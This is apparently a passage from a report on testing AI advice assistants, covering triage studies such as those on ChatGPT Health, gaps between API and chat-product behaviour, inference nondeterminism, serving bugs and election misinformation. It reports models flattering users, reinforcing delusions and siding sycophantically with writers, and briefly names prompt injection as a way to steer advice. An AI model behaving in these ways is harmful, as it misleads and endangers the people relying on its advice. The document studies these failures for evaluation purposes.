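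One of its rules for excluding participants could favour DeepSeek. The researchers exclude search-engine users who finish in under three minutes and DeepSeek users who finish in under six. If people who rush make worse decisions, the longer limit could make DeepSeek look better by removing more of them from its group. The limit may be longer because conversations take more time, but the published analysis should show how many people each rule removed.

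Trained users seem to get much more out of a model. In a randomised trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases with or without a language model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The cases and models differ from those of Bean and colleagues, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of training. But medical students know which findings to pass on and can check a suggested diagnosis against them, both of which the British participants found hard.

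### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation appeared in February. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how the researchers wrote 60 short case descriptions in 21 medical specialties. Three physicians set the right level of urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Each case had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, added someone who played down the symptoms, or introduced a barrier such as a lack of insurance, for a total of 960 responses. The product handled textbook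 emergencies such as strokes well. In one asthma case, however, it advised waiting even though its explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure.

ChatGPT Health also erred in the other direction. Hua and colleagues cite the study as finding that it recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, re-examined the 52%. The 60 vignettes are 30 cases in two versions, one with measurements such as laboratory values and one with only symptoms and history. The model had to answer with a letter: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for an emergency department now. For 24 vignettes, either of two neighbouring letters counts as correct. Only four vignettes have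 D as the sole correct answer: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each in both versions.

The headline rate comes from these four vignettes, each with 16 variants. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 33 of the 64 responses. It did so in 28 of the 32 asthma responses but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses. Because the rate combines two conditions with such different results, it is weak evidence about emergencies in general, although the press release presents it as a finding about them.

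#### The effect of the answer format

Ramaswamy and colleagues also instructed the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two studies to test how much such instructions matter. They used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

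In the first study, five models answered 17 new scenarios. They were correct 70.1% of the time when the messages were written in a patient's style without exam instructions, and 63.6% of the time in the exam format. The researchers then took one asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The count rose from 4 to 25 for GPT-5.2 and from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash. Two Claude models recommended emergency care in every run in both formats.

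In an earlier version of the paper, which had only this study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The second study undermined that conclusion, and they now write that it does not hold in general. In that study, they gave six models the original 60 vignettes, either unchanged or rewritten as a patient might put them, and asked for answers as either a letter or free text. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and converted the free-text answers into letters.

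| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording: correct | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording: correct | 84.4% | 78.7% |
| Original wording: emergencies under-triaged | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording: emergencies under-triaged | 20.8% | 50.0% |

This time free text scored slightly worse overall and much worse on the four emergency vignettes. With the patient's wording, the six models' failure rate was almost the same as the original study's.

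Much of this failure depends on how one scores a conditional answer. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, so they often marked such answers C. Every under-triaged free-text answer on the four vignettes was a C, and none was lower. A physician on the research team read two of the answers and judged both to be appropriate and safe.

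Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that a tester can change the 52% figure substantially without changing any medical facts, so it is not a stable property of current models. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't show that it is safe. Their free-text and letter answers also come from separate runs, so a model may have recommended something different in each. Only one physician checked the scoring, on a small sample. The results also don't address another finding in the press release, that the product's suicide-crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they would harm themselves.

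Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product that the public uses and found a serious weakness in its handling of asthma. But that finding depends on the answer key, and the physician in the replication doubted that an emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

Results differ on other sets of emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used the same kind of four-level scale with 112 psychiatric cases, including 28 emergencies. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 recognised all 28. But they chose the right level of care in only 42% to 46% of all cases, and mostly erred by recommending too much. A system that sends nearly everyone to hospital will miss few emergencies, so a low miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

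Neither side of the dispute had patients read the replies. This matters most for conditional answers, which appeared in 60% of the free-text responses in the second study. A physician can see that "go now if your ketones are high" is sound advice, but to follow it the patient has to own a meter, use it, interpret the reading and then leave the house. Bean and colleagues' participants lost most of the available information at this stage, between receiving a reasonable reply and making a decision. Scoring such an answer as a missed emergency is too harsh, but scoring it as a success assumes that the patient completes every step.

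### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Overreliance is acting on wrong advice that the user had reason to reject, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Many participants in Bean and colleagues' study underrelied on the model when they left out a relevant condition that it had named. Both mistakes can come from an inability to tell good advice from bad, so a warning that makes users more sceptical may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

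Average results can hide overreliance. Suppose 100 people face a decision that 50 of them would get right alone, and an assistant gives correct advice to 80. If everyone follows the advice, 80 people choose correctly instead of 50. But if the assistant's errors are unrelated to who needed help, about ten of the 20 people who got wrong advice would have chosen correctly alone. To find those ten, researchers have to record each person's decision before and after the advice, and include cases in which the advice is wrong.

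*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians who assess skin conditions answer 16 questions each, before and after seeing a model's answer, which gave 736 pairs of decisions. The invitation didn't mention that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The title gives the main result, which matches the example in that the physicians made better decisions on average but also adopted new errors from the model. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which people with medical training also restated their confidence after reading the model's analysis. This can show whether persuasive wording makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

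If physicians follow wrong advice in their own field, patients are unlikely to do better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated all three highly and hardly distinguished between them. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete were also harder for laypeople to understand.

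In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and non-clinicians rate the same triage conversations for qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. The two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. Each group had only two raters, so personal taste may account for some of the disagreement. Still, an operator that judges its health assistant by customer satisfaction would probably not notice if the advice got worse.

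Much less is known about what people do with the advice in daily life. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of the 63 had followed the advice and 19% had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The survey can't show how many people relied too much on the chatbots' advice, since nobody knows which advice was right. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, finds that in experiments on symptom advice, researchers mostly ask people what they would do and seldom observe what they did.

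### Decisions about money, insurance and purchases

All of these experiments concern health. None had people choose an insurance policy, a loan or a product with an assistant's help and compared their choices with a control group's. We can therefore only infer whether the gap is as large in such decisions from how it arises.

Insurance probably resembles medicine. A customer who asks which travel policy to buy may not know that her knee operation last year affects her cover, just as a patient may not know that a stiff neck is a warning sign. She may also read a correct sentence about an exclusion without realising that it applies to her. She may not discover the mistake until she makes a claim.

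Changing a flight should be easier in one respect, because the assistant can look up the ticket, the fare and the rules and so depends less on what the passenger says, although it still can't look up why she is travelling. In ordinary shopping, users know much of what matters, such as their budget and taste, and can often return a bad choice. Consumers have been found to reject about six in ten suggested products, so they don't simply obey a shopping assistant, but this finding doesn't establish whether they reject the right ones.

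Purchases also lack the kind of obvious right answer that doctors can agree on when a patient needs an ambulance, because two shoppers can sensibly buy different laptops. A researcher could avoid this problem by giving participants a fixed goal, such as finding the cheapest insurance policy that covers a stated list of risks, and counting how many succeed with an assistant, with a search engine or alone.

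### Designs that might help

Asking for missing facts is the most direct remedy, but models seldom do it unprompted. On Hua and colleagues' benchmark, 19.0% of responses asked for more information when they should have without any instruction, compared with 33.5% with a short instruction. Newer models are not reliably better. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested five models on 135 decision points from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 27.0% of the cases that called for a question, GPT-5.6 Luna 10.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash none. The two papers used different methods, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

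Having the facts does seem to improve accuracy. In Hua and colleagues' tests with the short instruction, accuracy averaged 58.4% over all stages of a case and 73.9% at the last stage, when the patient had disclosed everything. The last stages contain a different mix of correct answers, which may explain part of the difference.

An assistant's questions also have to be easy to find in its reply. Hua and colleagues print ChatGPT's reply to a user who wrote only that she felt dizzy. It began with advice to lie down, followed by more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance and a list of common causes. The questions she needed to answer came only after all this. Everything in the reply was relevant, but a dizzy person would have had trouble working out what to do first.

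Google researchers ran into the same problem while designing an assistant that asks more questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies in which people asked about their own health. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the second, the assistant put its questions inside or after long answers. Only one of ten participants answered them directly, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation.

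In the final study, 130 people tried both this version and an ordinary Gemini model, in random order. The new version asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Participants found the new version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which they would use next time. The study measured satisfaction, and the researchers had told participants not to act on the advice. Lay ratings are a poor guide to medical quality, so we don't know whether the questions led to better decisions. The two versions differed in layout as well as behaviour, so the study can't separate these effects.

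Google has also tried an interviewing chatbot in a clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Testing with real patients is a considerable advance on using written scenarios. But there was no comparison group, and people using an app at home don't have a physician ready to step in, as these patients did.

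Some designers restrict the model to established medical procedures. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that picks one of 100 American Medical Association flowcharts and uses it to decide what to ask next, so the patient doesn't have to guess what matters. In simulated conversations, the right chart was among the system's top three choices 95.3% of the time, and the system followed the charts correctly 99.1% of the time. These figures are impressive, but results from this kind of test did not predict how Bean and colleagues' participants would do. A real patient may misunderstand a question or answer a different one.

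Rules can also make advice worse. Heerschap and colleagues tested a prompted language model with and without additional triage rules on 10,030 records of emergency patients. With the rules, its answers were shorter, more readable and more repeatable, but accuracy fell from 57.5% to 42.8%, and the share of patients assigned too low an urgency rose from 13.1% to 29.8%.

Better instructions are relatively easy to try. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a prompt that told models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed to be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% of the 60 vignettes right with this prompt, compared with 74.2% with free text and no such prompt. The result comes from a single run and covers only the model's answers.

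Most of these designs address the facts that users leave out. Fewer address the larger loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment, which came after the model had named a relevant condition. An assistant could put one recommended action at the top of its reply and then ask the user what she intends to do, so that it could correct a misunderstanding. An operator could test such a change on people, with a control group, before release. This need not cost much. The 1,298 participants in the British study received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

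## Differences between the tested model and the served system

Even a careful test on real people is of limited use if customers later get a different assistant. An operator may test a model through one channel and serve customers through another, or change a setting after the test. The advice can then change even though the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. It can also depend on which chips do the arithmetic, what text the harness adds to the user's message, and how much the model reasons before it replies.

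### The same model through two channels

Researchers mostly test models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model without going through the chat product that the public mostly uses. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by sending the same questions through both channels to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. They asked each question five times per channel between March and May 2026, opening a new chat each time and turning off memory and, where they could, tools. They submitted each question to both channels within seconds so that an update in between couldn't explain a difference.

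All seven systems were less accurate on average in the chat product than through the API, with a mean gap of 3.4 percentage points over nine benchmarks. Repeated runs also agreed more often through the API (96.9%, compared with 94.8% in the chat product). The accuracy gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 4.6 points, about the same as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API. About two fifths of that gap comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% on it through the API and 75.0% in the chat product. Most other gaps were a few points, and in some cases the chat product did better.

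The benchmark with the largest average gap measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model reads a person's account of a conflict and, separately, a version that reverses who was in the wrong. Siding with the writer both times counts as sycophantic. The systems avoided this in 79.1% of pairs through the API but only 67.2% in the chat product. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 72.6% and 44.2%. For an operator choosing a model to advise customers, this gap probably matters more than a few points on school mathematics.

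Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat product. Adding published copies of the chat products' system prompts made the API's answers almost as variable as the chat product's, but hardly affected accuracy. The average accuracy gap between the two, counting differences in either direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and related settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons.

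The gap could still exist because the published prompts are incomplete or out of date, the chat product runs on different servers, or the companies use different weights under the same name. If the weights differ, some of the gap would be a difference between models, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

An airline that builds its own assistant on an API adds its own system prompt, tools and memory, and doesn't inherit the layers that OpenAI puts around ChatGPT. A benchmark score for the bare model doesn't cover either set of additions.

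### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

```
probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)
```

A high temperature T makes the token probabilities more even, and as T approaches zero the token with the highest score takes all the probability. At exactly zero, the software picks that token with no random choice, but the same input often still produces different replies because the scores vary slightly from run to run. Operators can also limit the choice to the k most likely tokens (top-k) or to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share (top-p).

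The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

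The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. To use the whole chip, the software splits long sums differently for small and large batches. A passenger who asks about her refund at noon may therefore get slightly different scores from one who sends the same words at 3 a.m. The number of other requests in the batch affects the rounding, but the text of those requests doesn't enter her answer.

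Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, also trace the problem to rounding, but say that the order of addition depends on the timing of parallel operations on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and disagrees, because when a model answers a request, its arithmetic normally doesn't depend on which operation finishes first, and an identical batch gives identical results. If batch size is the cause instead, engineers can fix the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size.

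Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The replies diverged further after that, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. When the lab used software that adds numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 replies were identical.

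That result strongly supports the batch explanation, at least for this setup. However, the fix slows replies. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best fixed-order version. An operator that rents a model through an API usually can't choose this software.

#### How much the variation matters

At temperature zero, rounding changes the reply only if two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A tiny change in the scores can therefore switch the choice completely at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, the same change only shifts the odds, though this can still affect the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is significant for tokens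 with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. The 9.15 is partly due to the test having only 30 problems, each worth more than three points. On a larger mathematics test, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Models that write long chains of reasoning varied more on the competition test than those that answer directly, probably because a longer text contains more near-ties. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

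The first divergence in the Feynman experiment was harmless because Queens is in New York City. A divergence would matter more if the model were nearly tied between recommending a refund and recommending a new seat. An operator therefore can't treat a single run at temperature zero as the model's definitive answer. Exact repeatability is still useful for debugging, because engineers can replay a failed conversation and see the same failure. But Harada's symptom tests showed that a repeatable answer can be wrong.

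### Serving bugs in August and September 2025

Rounding makes replies vary, but there is no reason to expect it to make them worse on average. Faults in the serving system, however, can lower their quality. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, and Anthropic eventually found three overlapping bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account.

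The most widespread bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. According to an unofficial summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, the misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

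The second bug began on 25 August with a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who wrote in English could get Thai characters in the middle of a reply. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was in the top-k step, which selects the most likely tokens. New code exposed an existing fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. InfoQ reports that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status page for the incident, added the older model Opus 3 to the models it listed as affected by one of the bugs.

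The model's weights did not cause any of the three problems. Whether a customer got a bad answer depended partly on where the operator rented the model. According to the unofficial summary, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and below 0.0004% on Google's. Two travel companies with the same model and system prompt could therefore have given customers bad answers at very different rates. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request usually went to the same wrong server, so bad replies clustered in certain conversations. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message.

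Ordinary tests were poorly suited to finding this. At the initial rate of 0.8%, about four of 500 independent test requests would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to change the average noticeably. A test on one kind of chip could also miss a fault on another, and Anthropic served Claude on three kinds. The company told users that each bug had different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. A unit test might have caught the compiler fault without anyone having to judge the quality of a reply.

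Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the faulty configuration and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised to make its quality tests more sensitive, run tests in more places, and develop better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality at busy times to save money. The company denied ever doing this. The batch effect is consistent with the denial, since a busy server changes the rounding without anyone intending to make the answers worse.

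### Changes to effort, memory and instructions in March and April 2026

The next year, Anthropic had a similar episode with a different cause. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which affected Claude Code and two related products. The changes involved a reasoning setting, the stored conversation and the system prompt. An assistant for patients or passengers also has these, so the same mistakes could happen there. However, none of the affected products is a consumer advice product, and the incident is not evidence that anyone received bad health or travel advice.

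#### A lower reasoning effort

Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it replies. More effort generally gives better answers but takes longer and costs more. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen.

Anthropic had seen the drop in quality in its own tests. They showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company judged a good exchange. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. Before then, it had added notices telling people they could change the setting, but most kept the default. Users of a health assistant may have no such setting, in which case they have to accept the operator's choice. An average over many tasks is also a poor basis for that choice if the few tasks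 that need long reasoning have the highest stakes.

#### A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning along with the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. Anthropic keeps recent input in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a long pause the cache expires, and the whole input has to be processed again at full cost. On 26 March, Anthropic therefore introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

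A bug repeated the deletion with every later request in that session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, it lost even the reasoning for the current task.

Suppose the passenger with the cancelled flight asks for options at breakfast. The assistant rules out a cheap connection because the layover is too short, but doesn't mention this in its reply. By the time she returns after lunch, a harness with the same bug would have deleted the reason, and the assistant might recommend the connection. The visible conversation would still look complete.

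The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and automated tests seldom include such a pause. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. When engineers later had two Claude models review the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

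#### A length limit in the system prompt

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its replies, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

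A length limit can do more harm in advice than in programming. The airline's assistant could recommend the 6:10 flight in well under 100 words, but the easiest sentence to leave out would be the warning that the passenger gives up her refund. A test that checks only whether the recommended flight arrives on time would not detect the omission.

#### Why the cause was hard to find

The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. None of the changes affected the API, so a customer who suspected a problem and tested the model there would have found nothing wrong.

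Anthropic says more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. For every change to the system prompt, it plans to run broad tests on each model and continue removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects. It also plans to release changes that might reduce quality to a small share of users first, with a waiting period. These remedies address the second and third faults well. The first was a mistake of judgment, which more testing would help prevent only if the operator knows how much quality its users would give up for speed.

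### Tools, filters and the dispute over voting answers

A product's tools can also differ from the ones used in testing. A flight search might return "18:10" in the test system and "6:10" in the live one, so the model has to guess whether the flight leaves in the morning or the evening. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handle changed formats well. But a model cannot recover information that the live system leaves out. If a tool is missing, the model may answer from what it learned in training.

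Elections are a good example because candidates and deadlines change after training ends. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI services that Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, ran before the US midterms. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained wrong or outdated facts, and 5.9% could have led somebody to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

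NPR, the US public radio network, reported in November that Anthropic had responded to the results by saying some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface (API). The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. The company has described two election safeguards: a banner that directs users to a nonpartisan voting guide, and web search for current information. The banner is part of the chat product, and API users normally get web search only if they turn it on. In Anthropic's own tests with over 600 midterm questions, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. If search was available in the nonprofit's test and the models used it as often, skipped searches can't explain most of the one-in-three error rate.

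The web results are the stronger reply because, if they really were comparable, inactive safeguards explain little of the problem and voters were getting wrong answers too. To settle this, testers would have to ask both interfaces the same questions on the same day and publish the two error rates side by side, as Wang and colleagues did for their benchmarks. An operator that tests only in English would also miss the higher failure rate the nonprofit found in Spanish, where 32% of voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

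Filters are separate programs that check a message or a reply and can block it, change it or add a notice. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* attributes some large differences between chatbots and APIs to safeguards that companies add only to their own chatbots. The evidence is mixed on whether these safeguards make the chatbots behave better. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and got less hostile answers through the API than through the chatbots. Questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to a model's advice, but differences in conversations also go in both directions.

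Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded every reply. With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat product. The chat product also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the chat product did worse. The study has only 14 conversations per combination of model and channel, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But because the direction of the difference changed between models, an operator can't predict how its product will behave by applying a standard correction to an API score.

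### Silent version changes by a supplier

An operator that rents a model also depends on the supplier not to change it. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from October 2025 with those of SpiralBench, a benchmark that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. The GPT-5 model had the same name in the API both times, but its behaviour differed. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as intense as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

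Differences in how the two teams ran the test could explain some of this. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same over the two months, so a change to GPT-5 is the more likely explanation. The change was an improvement in this case, but an operator that had written its system prompt to compensate for the August behaviour would have had to test it again.

The model's name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`, was some indication that the model could change, because a name ending in "latest" is an alias that the supplier can point at a new version at any time. Many suppliers also offer dated versions, such as `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`, one of the models in Wang and colleagues' study. These are meant to keep the weights fixed, so new training can't change the product's behaviour overnight. A dated version doesn't protect against faults in the supplier's servers, and it only postpones the change because suppliers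 eventually withdraw old versions.

A product can also switch models during a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI routes particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and that outsiders have no way to test this routing automatically on a large scale. This makes it harder to learn how ChatGPT handles a crisis, since crisis conversations are the most likely to go to a different model.

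### Testing the system that users receive

Unlike outside researchers, operators control most of the layers and can examine them. The following procedure combines the controls that Wang and colleagues used with the changes Anthropic made after its 2026 incident, and adds checks for assistants that take actions.

1. **Record the configuration.** Before each test, write down the model's dated name, the supplier or cloud service, the system prompt, reasoning effort, sampling settings, tool descriptions, filters and harness version. State the reasoning effort in every request, because a supplier can change its default. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a worse score reflects a change in the system.

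2. **Use the public version.** Install the app that customers have and log in with an ordinary account, without the experimental features that staff get. Testers at an airline need real test bookings that they can cancel afterwards. They should check the booking system after each conversation.

3. **Test the bare model at the same time.** Send the same messages and facts through the API and through the product, within seconds of each other. If only the product gives bad answers, the fault is probably in the operator's own layers. If both do, the model or the supplier's servers are the likelier cause. For tasks that need live data, the API version needs the same tool results, or the comparison is unfair.

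4. **Repeat every case.** Wang and colleagues ran each question five times and rotated the runs among several accounts. An operator should also spread them over busy and quiet hours and over every region and cloud service it uses. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average with error bars. For consequential decisions, the operator should also count the cases that failed even once.

5. **Include awkward sessions.** Leave some conversations idle for more than an hour and then continue them. Make others long enough for the harness to drop early messages, and send a new message while a tool is running. Turn off the search tool in some runs to see whether the assistant admits that it can't check. Repeat a sample in every language that customers use. Wang and colleagues turned off memory to make their comparison clean, but an operator whose product has memory should test with it both on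 and off.

6. **Check the grading by hand.** A program that extracts answers from the API may misread the product's formatting and report a difference that doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues converted both kinds of reply to plain text before scoring them. They then reviewed 1,280 items by hand, mostly ones the program had marked wrong, and agreed with it on 98.7%.

7. **Change one thing at a time.** Treat a new line in the system prompt as a new version of the product and run the full set of tests, including cases where a shorter answer might leave out a warning. Then release it to a small share of users and wait before extending it. The wait should be long enough for people to return to old conversations, because some bugs only appear then.

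8. **Keep testing after release.** Run a fixed set of cases through the public product every day and compare the results with those from the release date. A small drop takes many conversations to detect, but a short daily test can quickly reveal a missing tool, a broken filter or replies in the wrong alphabet. If the scores change on a day when the operator changed nothing, it should ask the supplier what changed and repeat the full test before relying on the earlier results.

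## Sellers, advertisers and attackers who steer the advice

An operator can test the exact system its customers use and still give them advice that serves someone else's interests. An assistant is loyal if it acts on the user's interests and instructions even when other people would gain from a different choice. Loyalty is separate from accuracy, because an assistant can steer a shopper to the more expensive of two products without saying anything false. Loyalty also requires more than obedience. If a user asks for the cheapest washing machine and that machine won't fit in his kitchen, a loyal assistant tells him so and lets him decide.

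Suppose an assistant recommends a $600 flight when a $400 one would suit the user better. There are four common explanations:

- The model has a choice bias, such as a habit of picking whatever comes first in a list.
- The operator earns a commission from the airline and has told the model to favour it.
- The airline has written a persuasive listing, and it swayed the model.
- Somebody has planted text that the model obeys as an instruction, which is prompt injection.

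The user sees the same reply in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Better training may remove a bias, for example, but won't help much if the operator asked for the biased advice.

### Habits that favour some sellers

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what makes a model pick one product over another. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they generated 500 pages with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so the badges carried no information about quality. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at a screenshot and bought one product for a typical person.

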